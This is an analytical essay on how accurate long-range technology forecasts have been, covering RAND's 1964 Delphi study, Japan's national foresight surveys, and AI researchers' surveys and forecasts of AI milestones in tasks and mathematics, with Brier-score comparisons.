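In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked six panels of experts about the next fifty years of science, automation, space travel, weapons, population and war. About 150 people received questionnaires and 82 answered at least one. Half of the 82 were staff or consultants of the RAND Corporation, the California research organisation that Gordon and Helmer worked with. The study was a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary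 of the group's anonymous answers. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

The science panel first listed 49 inventions that its members considered "urgently needed and feasible" within fifty years. For each invention, every expert then estimated the probability of its arrival in each of a series of future periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to calculate the year by which each expert thought the invention had an even chance of existing. They reported the median of those years and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the experts. For "reliable weather forecasts", the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988. Where the experts disagreed widely, Gordon and Helmer asked for reasons in the next questionnaire and sometimes reworded the item.

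By the last round, the gap between the quartiles had typically shrunk to five-eighths of its original size, but closer agreement does not necessarily mean better forecasts. For example, the automation panel estimated when a machine would understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. Between the third and fourth questionnaires, the quartiles narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000, and the median moved from 1995 to 1990. No machine could do this before the 2020s, so the new median was less accurate than the old one.

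Experts disagreed more about distant events, and the disagreement grew fairly regularly with distance. If the median date was 30 years away, the quartiles were on average about 20 and 50 years away. Some panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident the event would happen, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for 50% confidence.

### What became of the RAND dates

| Development | Median | Quartiles | Outcome |
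|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | 1969 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not yet |
| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not yet |
| Machine scoring above 150 on an IQ test | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not yet, if it means one treatment for all |
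| Rocket transport between any two points on Earth | 2000 | 1985–never | Not yet |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2020 | 1990–never | Not yet |

The wrong forecasts in the table all gave dates that were too early. But the table is not a random sample of the study's more than 130 technological developments, because Gordon and Helmer had singled out most of its entries for their possible military uses.

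Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced a fusion reaction that gave off more energy than the lasers had delivered to the fuel. The facility as a whole still used far more energy than it produced, and no power station runs on fusion in 2026. The science panel's median is therefore already 40 years too early, and even its upper quartile is 26 years too early. If the usual ratio of 1.8 held for fusion, the typical panellist would have been 90% confident of it by about

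$$1964 + 1.8 \times 22 \approx 2004$$

The same panel was also much too early on weather control, which depends on quite different science. Bad luck could explain one miss at 90%, as with Fermi's ten percent, but it is a less convincing explanation for both of the panel's misses.

The space forecasts failed for a different reason, a cut in the United States space budget. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. The space panel had agreed closely about the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the "rather firm timetable" its members expected to keep. The experts agreed largely because they shared a plan, and their agreement did not make the plan any more likely to be carried out.

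Only the weapons panel gave separate dates for a crash programme and for business as usual. Its members thought a crash programme would at least halve the wait for more than half of the weapons. The science panel gave a single date for fusion, so nobody can tell how much of its error came from misjudging the physics and how much from expecting more money than fusion research received. The same difficulty applies in reverse to AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, because a rich company put more effort into them than forecasters had assumed.

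### Japan's national surveys

Japan's government has run Delphi surveys about every five years since 1971, on a much larger scale than RAND's. Each topic describes a development and specifies a stage, such as working out a mechanism, developing a technique, practical use or widespread use. This avoids much of the confusion between feasibility and adoption. Experts choose a year in each of two rounds, and the median becomes the forecast. Yokoo and Koshiba report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round of the tenth survey pushed back the dates of about a fifth of the topics.

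These surveys are unusual because the organisers later check the forecasts. For the ninth survey, panels of experts judged whether each topic from the first five had been realised fully, partly or not at all. About 70% had been realised at least in part (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). Yokoo wrote the article for NISTEP, the science policy institute that now runs the surveys.

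That figure depends heavily on the word "partly". 未来工学研究所's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), from a Japanese foresight institute, gives the results for each survey roughly 20 years after it took place:

| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
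| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

After 20 years, between a tenth and just over a quarter of the topics had come true by a strict standard, and between 64% and 84% had by a lenient one. The lenient standard is very broad, since it also counts multi-part topics where only some parts have happened, and topics that have been realised from some points of view but not from others.

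The fall in full realisation from 28% to 10% doesn't show that the experts got worse. Topics with near dates made up 24% of the first survey and less than 2% of the fifth, so later experts were mostly predicting things they expected to take longer. Later surveys also had more topics about widespread use, which depends on society as well as technology and is harder to judge.

The most recent check, described in 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys, including those from the fifth that earlier judges had marked as unrealised. The procedure was more careful this time. The checkers first searched press releases and news reports for evidence, then sent the topics they could not settle to a network of experts, and finally had specialists review the verdicts. They too found that about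 70% of the topics had been fully or partly realised.

### Topics that slipped and topics that came early

The 70% does not measure whether the experts got the dates right. A development they expected in 1985 that arrived in 2005 counts as a success. Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when a topic had been realised, so there is no average delay to report.

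On some topics, the forecasts did slip. In 1977 the experts expected practical techniques for preventing the spread of cancer through the body by 1993. The next three surveys gave dates of around 2001, 2004 and 2009 (each is a rounded average of two panels' answers). The ninth survey, in 2009, expected a drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032. Between 1977 and 2009, the expected date slipped by at least 30 years. The pattern was already visible in 1992, and it gave good reason to distrust the new date.

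Yokoo also found that the share of fully realised topics grew as more time passed, but that the share judged unrealised, roughly 30%, did not shrink. Many late topics may therefore be realised extremely late or never. Some had become pointless. For example, the experts expected an international network of ISDN, a digital telephone technology, by 2004. The judges marked it unrealised because another technology had overtaken it, although people got the connections through the internet.

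Other topics were realised earlier than forecast. In 1992 the experts expected 46 life-science topics to be realised after 2010, but the judges considered 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two such topics had been realised early. Across all fields and surveys, 20–30% of the topics forecast for after the check had already been fully or partly realised by then.

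Cloning was the clearest case of a technology arriving earlier than experts forecast. Shortly before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts answering the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from body cells by 2015. A laboratory had already done this by July 1996, when Dolly was born, nearly two decades before the forecast date.

Most of the other examples are less convincing. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that came more than five years early, nine of them in life science or medicine, but the judges rated all thirteen as only partly realised. They include AI that imitates the brain's thought processes and an explanation of the neurobiology behind human emotion. One could easily point to partial progress on either in 2009 or argue that neither had happened. Judges have much less room to be generous about an energy topic that requires a working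 plant, which may explain some of the difference between the fields.

The fields also differed in how often their topics came true. Health, life science, environment and safety did well when partial successes counted, while information technology did well on full realisation. Transport and energy did badly on both measures. Technical problems were the most common reason for failure, but cost was also often a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology.

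### Scoring mixed collections of forecasts

Muehlhauser looked for systematic checks of long-range forecasts and found only a handful. One was a 2002 paper by Richard Albright on 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, had called "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright's judges decided that fewer than half had arrived on time. The share was about 80% in computing and communications, but below half in every other field.

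Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities. If "very likely" meant 90%, and exactly half of the innovations had come true, their Brier score would have been

$$0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.41$$

which is much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. With fewer than half correct, the score would be worse still.

In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues published the largest study of which features of a forecast are associated with accuracy. Carie Mullins, one of the team, had described the data and scoring in detail in a 2012 report. Of the nine features the team compared, only forecasting method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, gave more accurate forecasts than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. However, the events that experts predicted were the most likely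 to happen eventually. Experts seem to have been better at predicting what would happen than when, which fits the Japanese results.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) judged forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 to be quite accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as moving or destroying things. The overall verdict was more favourable than the one on Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, but the two sets may have differed in difficulty and different people judged them, so the comparison does not show that the military forecasters were more skilful.

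Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were about as likely to put an event too late as too early, which counts against the common belief that technology forecasts are nearly always too optimistic. But opposite errors in different fields can cancel out in a mixed collection, as when energy projects arrive later than forecast and advances in biology arrive earlier. The choice of what to forecast also affects the results. RAND's science panel chose inventions that its own members thought feasible, which favours things people are already hopeful about. Lists also omit breakthroughs that nobody has thought of, as Gordon and Helmer acknowledged, so the scores don't count experts' failure to imagine them as pessimism.

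### Muehlhauser's criticism

Muehlhauser concluded in 2019 that it was hard to learn much from any of these exercises. Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. Most have no probabilities and no simple baseline to compare them with, and the forecasters often had little reason to expect anyone to check them. Even a precise forecast may be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, two sources give different figures for the true number, and one of them counts only people aged 15 and over.

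Four of his five examples of vague forecasts come from the RAND study, including the central data store with "wide access". Gordon and Helmer had already conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the date of something that could only happen gradually. In one ambiguous item, the panel's median date for effective birth control by a pill "or other simple and inexpensive means" was 1970, although American regulators had approved the pill in 1960.

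Some of the vagueness that makes old forecasts impossible to score, though, came from the people who wrote them up. Muehlhauser asks what would count as one of the "high-IQ machines" forecast for 2000. That phrase comes from Gordon and Helmer's prose summary. The questionnaire was clearer in this case, since it specified a score above 150 and said that giving the right answers was enough to count as understanding. The summary also dropped the probabilities. It stated that fusion "will be a source of new energy" by 2000, when the experts had given only a year by which they thought fusion had an even chance.

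Muehlhauser also wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies had ever checked the forecasts. Japan's surveys are an exception, but they don't resolve his main objections. The experts gave years without probabilities, so Brier scores can't be calculated. The checks also ignored the dates, so a result like "70% realised" is little help in judging how far to trust the dates in the next survey.

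The better record of information technology forecasts is harder to dismiss because it appears in the strict Japanese category, in Albright's results and in Kott and Perconti's, which used different forecasts and judges. Vague wording could explain it only if it favoured computing in all three. Muehlhauser's point about baselines still applies, though. Computing power grew steadily for decades, so anyone who extended the trend might have done as well as the experts.

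His criticism applies most strongly to threshold events. Five of his six examples of precise forecasts are about quantities, such as world population, the fuel efficiency of American cars and the carbon dioxide in the air. Only the sixth, a 1975 forecast that a particular satellite system would relay data at gigabit rates by 2000, is about what a technology would be able to do.

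## AI researchers' forecasts of specific tasks, 2016 to 2023

Muehlhauser complained that most old technology forecasts had no probabilities and that the forecasters had little reason to expect anyone to check them. Surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, are better in both respects. In 2016 the group asked when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay or beating the best players at the video game StarCraft, and it asked about the same tasks again in 2022 and 2023. The respondents gave probabilities as well as dates, and the first ten-year forecasts fell due in mid-2026.

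### How the surveys worked

AI Impacts did not pick experts by reputation. It wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Who received an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Authors at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences |
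| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Authors at six conferences and journals |

Grace and colleagues, who ran the surveys, compared the 2016 respondents with a sample of people who had not replied. The respondents had fewer citations on average, about 2,700 compared with 4,500, and had spent less time in the field. But neither measure predicted when someone expected machines to outdo humans at everything, so the low response rate probably introduced little bias. The random assignment of four tasks to each respondent is a bigger limitation. A computer vision specialist might have had to forecast when AI would write pop songs and play poker, so the respondents were experts on AI as a whole but often not on the tasks they were given.

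The surveys asked when each task would be feasible for one of the best-resourced laboratories, not when anyone would do it. Half the respondents gave years for three fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The analysts averaged the gamma curves from both halves, and the group's headline date for a task is the year when the combined curve reaches 50%.

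The average included people who answered "never", whereas the Edmonton average left out the chess sceptics. In 2023 the team entered "never" as 100 million years, which gives a curve close to zero and lowers the group's probabilities. The choice of a gamma curve matters less, since AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* replaced it with curves that pass exactly through each person's three points, and the group forecast hardly changed.

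An average forecast can still hide a large disagreement. One task was to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. Respondents who answered in years gave this a 50% chance within 8.5 years, while those who answered in probabilities gave it just a 10% chance within ten years. The combined forecast, which matched neither group's typical answer, reached 50% after 17.6 years.

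### Levermore's score for the 2016 forecasts

Patrick Levermore, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the fixed-probabilities answers in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He used the forecasts for 5.5 years ahead and counted anything publicly achieved within the following year, because a laboratory might need a year to carry out a task once it was feasible. He estimated that the experts had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible at 5.5 years, and he judged that 10 had been achieved by the time he checked. The experts' Brier score was 0.21.

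To see whether other forecasts would have done better, he scored three altered versions, with all the dates stretched by a factor of 1.5, shrunk by the same factor, or shuffled among the tasks. All three scored worse. But he rounded each probability down to the last figure the experts had stated, a flaw that affects the comparison. For example, they gave AI a 10% chance of transcribing speech as well as a typical person within five years and a 50% chance within ten, so he scored them as giving 10% at 5.5 years. A straight line between the two points gives 14%. The last column shows all the scores recalculated with straight lines.

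| Version of the forecasts | Levermore's score | With straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Every date 1.5 times closer | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Dates shuffled among tasks | 0.31 | 0.27 (average of all shuffles) |

Levermore thought the rounding penalised the experts unfairly. It lowers the number of tasks they expected from about 9, using straight lines, to 6.8. But it hardly changes their score, because higher probabilities help on the tasks that happened and hurt on those that did not. Using straight lines does reduce their lead over the alternatives, with the experts' dates beating the stretched and shrunken ones by only 0.01 to 0.03.

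A single verdict can change the score by that much. An earlier version of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gave the experts a score of 0.19. Levermore then changed two verdicts. He decided that no AI had beaten the best StarCraft players, which did not affect the score because he had scored that forecast as 50%. He also decided that AI could explain its moves in computer games to a layman, which the experts had given a 10% chance, and this raised their score to 0.21.

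Several other verdicts are debatable. Levermore counted the history essay as not achieved in February 2023, and the opposite verdict would have raised the score to 0.24. He counted writing simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, as achieved. But under the question's terms, the system would have only a description of a sorted list and examples of lists being sorted, whereas language models had already been trained on many sorting programs. A strict judge could have counted this task as not achieved, which would have brought the score back to 0.19.

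It is harder to tell whether the experts knew which tasks would come first. Levermore took the poor score of the shuffled dates as slight evidence that they did, but he tried only one shuffle, and it was an unlucky one. Shuffled forecasts also lose points for being confident about the wrong tasks. A person with no idea which tasks were easier could avoid that by giving every task the experts' average of 29%, and would have scored 0.22, the same as the experts. So although the experts were right about how many tasks AI would manage, their judgement about individual tasks added almost nothing to their score.

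### The ten-year forecasts

Respondents filled in the first survey in May and June 2016, so the probabilities they gave for "within the next 10 years" can now be scored without any rounding. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answer for each task. The ten tasks below come from language, coding, games and robotics, and count as achieved only if somebody has publicly done them. (The survey's mathematics tasks had much lower probabilities and belong with the other forecasts about mathematics.)

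| Task | Chance within ten years | Achieved by mid-2026? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
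| Write simple Python programs | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players from a video of the screen | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 55% | No | 0.30 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | 57.5% | No | 0.33 |

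The Brier score is

$$\frac{0.25+0.12+0.56+0.36+0.25+0.09+0.49+0.81+0.30+0.33}{10} \approx 0.36$$

which is clearly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Yet the probabilities add up to 5.7 tasks and 6 happened, so the experts were again right about the total.

The researchers underestimated progress on language and coding and overestimated it on games and robotics. They gave the five language and coding tasks an average probability of 46%, and AI achieved all five, while they gave the five games and robotics tasks an average of 69%, and AI achieved only poker. Levermore noticed the same split in 2023. Forecasters have continued to underestimate progress in software. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, and by early March the forecast already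 looked too low.

The two games may not have been mastered more because laboratories lacked interest than because AI lacked the capability. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft players in 2019, but it received data from the game instead of watching the screen, and DeepMind moved on to other work. Angry Birds, in which the player knocks down towers with a catapult, has an annual AI competition but little appeal to large laboratories. Respondents were told to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to attempt a task. If one of the best-resourced laboratories could have mastered both games within a year, which seems likely, both forecasts were right and the score falls to 0.24, only just better than answering 50% every time.

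The judgments on the robotics tasks are more certain. Robots fold laundry in demonstrations, but generally more slowly than a shop employee, and no general-purpose robot can build any LEGO set it is given. If a laboratory's robot could have matched the shop employee, the overall score would improve by only 0.01, because the forecast was close to 50%.

Robots did better than expected at running. The experts gave a 30% chance that a two-legged robot would beat the fastest humans over 5 kilometres of city streets. No robot has raced them over that distance, so the table omits this task. But in April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in a little over 50 minutes, well under the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometres in about 12 minutes. Counting the race as an eleventh task, and as achieved, gives a score of 0.37. The robots that were late had to handle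 cloth and small parts, which is a different problem from running fast.

### Truck drivers

The 2016 survey also asked some respondents about whole occupations, including truck driving. An occupation counted as fully automatable once machines could do it without help, better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone used them. Half of the sample gave truck driving a 50% chance of reaching this point within ten years. The other half estimated when the chance would reach 50%, and also answered ten years.

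Ten years later, machines have taken over a small part of truck drivers' work. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no human driving in 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer. A highway route between two depots is much easier than the range of roads, weather, loading yards and breakdowns a truck driver handles. The milestone, as the survey defined it, has almost certainly not been reached, but a 50% forecast is weak evidence of the experts' skill or lack of it.

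Their later dates will be more informative. Respondents who gave 50% for 2026 also gave 75% for 2036. Adjusting for the decade that has passed without success, as with Mosca's forecasts, puts the chance for 2036 at

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 50\%$$

The other half of the sample gave a 90% chance by 2036, which the same calculation reduces to 80%. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 expected truck driving to become automatable later than those surveyed in 2016 had.

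### Tasks that moved later, and tasks already done

In their paper on the two later surveys, Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that the expected date had moved later for 15 of them, including truck driving, and earlier for 3. Moving the date later was reasonable for tasks such as StarCraft and laundry, where the original date had passed or was about to pass without success, but much less reasonable for tasks that AI had already done.

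AI Impacts kept every task from the 2016 survey on its list, including those it might have considered finished. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, reviewed the 2022 answers and found that respondents had given future dates for some tasks AI had already done. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Alexander judged that AI had learned to write simple Python programs and to sort unfamiliar images into classes in 2021, but respondents expected both in 2025.

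One possible defense of the researchers is that the questions misled them. A researcher who sees an apparently solved problem on a survey about the future may assume that the question means something harder. Respondents could have answered zero years, and a few did, but most people would hesitate to. Alexander tested this defense with five tasks that, in his view, ChatGPT could do when it was released, within four months of the survey's close. No public system had done these tasks when the survey was taken, so the questions should not have seemed odd. The median answers were still between four and ten years. The researchers did not know that the tasks were already feasible by the survey's definition, since a laboratory was about to release a system that could do all five.

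Alexander's overall count for 2022 looks even worse, with nine tasks arriving earlier than the median forecast and none later. But no task could have been late yet, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024. Since then, the respondents' dates for Angry Birds (2024) and StarCraft (2025) have passed without a public success. The early date of his count doesn't affect his other finding. Respondents had given eight of the nine early tasks less than a 10% chance of success so soon, and a well-calibrated group should seldom be that surprised.

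By contrast, Alexander called the 2016 forecasts "just right". Six tasks had come earlier than the median date and six later, and only Angry Birds had missed the date by which experts gave it a 90% chance. He was especially impressed by the forecast for the history essay, which experts had expected AI to manage in 2023 and he judged it had managed that year.

That success depends on using the date of 2023, which comes from the half of respondents who supplied years. The half who supplied probabilities gave the essay only a 25% chance by 2026, and the group curve, which combines the two, reached 50% in early 2026. Nobody reading the survey in 2016 could have known that the first group would be right. The even split between early and late is also better evidence about the average pace of progress than about particular tasks, which the experts forecast badly according to the ten-year scores.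 In the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did.

Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds right, such as three for something easy and five to ten for something harder, whatever year it is. If so, the predicted dates should have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022. If respondents had fixed dates in mind and learned nothing new, the dates should not have slipped at all. The median slip was three years. A stock answer of six or seven years would have been about right for the essay task in 2016 but too late in 2022, so the first survey's good result is weaker evidence of foresight.

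The 2023 respondents did react to events. About a year after ChatGPT appeared, they brought forward 21 of the 32 dates, and the average shift across all the tasks was one year earlier. AI Impacts also added seven tasks that year, including finding and patching a security flaw, and building a website that takes payments, from scratch and without human help. Respondents gave AI an even chance of building the website by 2028, and coding agents could do it by 2026. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

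## Olympiad gold and famous open problems in mathematics

Of the 32 tasks in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the two that researchers expected AI to master last were both in mathematics. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for North American undergraduates, in about 34 years, or by 2050, and of proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish by about 2060. In July 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Several other groups had given dates or probabilities for similar events, and most expected them to take much longer.

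### Gold at the Olympiad

Olympiad contestants have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems and write out proofs. Gold usually takes about five correct solutions, though in some years four are enough. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the 2025 contest, reports that no AI had yet reached gold. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved four problems in 2024, and the best general-purpose language models could solve two of six in a similar American contest in 2025.

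That July, OpenAI and Google each had a language model perform at gold-medal level, and Google's model solved five of the six problems. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the company's model worked under the same rules as human contestants, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

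In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' median date was about ten years too late and the experts' about five. The table adds the probabilities from Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, made the year before:

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
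|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 0.71 |

All four scores are very poor, and they make the two groups in the tournament look almost equally wrong. The likelihood ratio separates them more clearly:

$$\frac{8.6\%}{2.3\%} \approx 3.7$$

Someone who trusted the two groups equally on this subject before AI won gold should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. If AI had failed to win gold, they should have favoured the superforecasters by only 1.07 to 1 (97.7 to 91.4).

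The ratio of 3.7 to 1 only compares the experts with the superforecasters. A forecast of 50% would have beaten the experts by almost 6 to 1. A single result at 3.7 to 1 is also modest evidence. Two independent results like it would give 14 to 1 and three would give 52 to 1, but the tournament's other mathematics question, about a set of contest problems called MATH, was not independent of this one. The experts gave the actual score on MATH a 21.4% chance and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%. Multiplying the two questions' ratios gives almost 9 to 1, which is too high because the same improvement in language models produced both results.

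The experts may also have done better here only because they expected faster progress in general. In the same tournament, specialists expected the cost of clean hydrogen to fall faster than the superforecasters did, which made the specialists' forecasts less accurate.

### Why Christiano said 8%

Christiano first gave AI less than a 4% chance of winning gold. He doubled that after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he explained in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market about the bet. He thought the hardest Olympiad problems, especially those that fit no standard method, were far beyond machines, and he kept his forecast for the hardest problem at 4%. Gold seemed more likely to him because it depended more on luck. An AI would have four chances between 2022 and 2025, and one of those years might have an unusually easy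 set of problems.

In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought gold was easier still. The reader argued that ordinary algebra software could already handle most geometry problems once someone had translated them into equations, and that in a year like 2015 a specialised program might solve five of the six problems without any general ability. This was a good reason to forecast a probability above 8%, but as with Hsu's forecast for Go, the conclusion was better than the argument for it. AI did not win gold this way. Both of the 2025 systems were language models, and OpenAI's researcher stressed that its method was not specific to the task.

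Other readers gave higher probabilities. One gave gold a 30% chance and, when asked why, called it "just an intuition". Another reported betting the market's price down from 58% to 40% and considered the bet an obvious bargain. All of these forecasts would have scored better than any in the table. They are weak evidence of skill, though, because when enough people volunteer a forecast, some will be close. The market also behaved oddly in its early days.

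Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and that it would be general evidence that his "error bars are too narrow". Few forecasters specify such updates beforehand. Doing so makes a miss harder to explain away, and it links a question that resolves within four years to one that will take much longer to resolve.

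Forecasts had become more accurate by the time AI systems were close to winning gold. Before the 2025 contest, the 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* had a median forecast of November 2025. The question required a publicly available model, so the systems that won gold in July did not meet its terms at the time.

### The MATH contest of 2021

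The superforecasters' 2.3% is harder to excuse because an earlier contest had already badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose research group had released the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts from the prediction site Hypermind. Forecasters estimated the best AI score on MATH at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The best score at the time was 6.9%. They predicted 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasts were so high.

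The forecasters had predicted a best score of 12.7% for 30 June 2022. The actual best was 50.3%, far outside their 90% range and close to what they had expected for mid-2025. It came from Google's Minerva, a language model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, whose result came out on the day of the deadline. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high.

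Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had just done a poor job. The prize money was about $20 per person for each question, too little to pay for much research. Hypermind's software also limited how widely they could spread their probabilities, and most of them were used to forecasting geopolitics. But he had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the 2026 score. Its members used software without that limit, and Minerva's 2022 score was still around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast. He concluded that progress really had been surprising, and that most machine-learning researchers would have been even further off. When his group released MATH, at least one person had called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

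Steinhardt changed his mind about the researchers a year later. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he compares forecasts for 2023 and 2024 and finds that the AI experts in the 2022 tournament had done better than the superforecasters. He had based his low opinion of experts on hallway conversations, whereas experts in the tournament gave numbers and were paid a little for accuracy. He now thinks that experts' formal forecasts deserve more trust than their informal remarks. He also mentions an alternative explanation, that experts who agree to register forecasts are more likely to be right than those who don't.

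The superforecasters' first answers in the tournament show how much the forecasts depended on keeping up with the news. Around July 2022 they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50%. Steinhardt says some superforecasters may have run out of time, and the experts may have looked better partly because they heard about Minerva before answering.

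His own forecast for June 2023, made just after Minerva, was good. The best score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. He had listed ways the score could improve, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each might add. Most of them happened, though he forgot that larger models would also learn from more data. His task was much easier than that of the 2021 forecasters, because he could reason about improvements to a system that already worked.

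The resolution criteria mattered here too. Within weeks, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code scored 84.3%, but the question assumed that AI would work without a calculator, as entrants to many of the original contests had to. A program on a fast enough computer can solve some of those problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

### Forecasts for a Millennium Prize problem

Olympiad problems have known solutions that some teenagers can find in an afternoon, but nobody knows in advance whether existing ideas are enough to solve an open problem. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven open problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them.

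In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on LEAP, a panel that has answered regular questions on AI since June 2025. One of its first surveys covered these problems. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on AI policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons.

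The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A straight line between the 2030 and 2040 figures reaches 50% in about 2037. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%.

The nearer figures are close to what someone could have got without knowing anything about AI. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions kept arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one within five years would be

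$$1 - e^{-0.04 \times 5} \approx 18\%$$

and the chances for two and fifteen years would be about 8% and 45%. These are the chances of a solution by anyone. If AI was going to play a substantial part in whatever mathematicians solved next, then 10% and 20% leave almost no room for AI to speed mathematics up before 2030. A rate based on a single solution is very rough, but it suggests that the typical expert expected AI to make a difference to these problems mainly in the 2030s.

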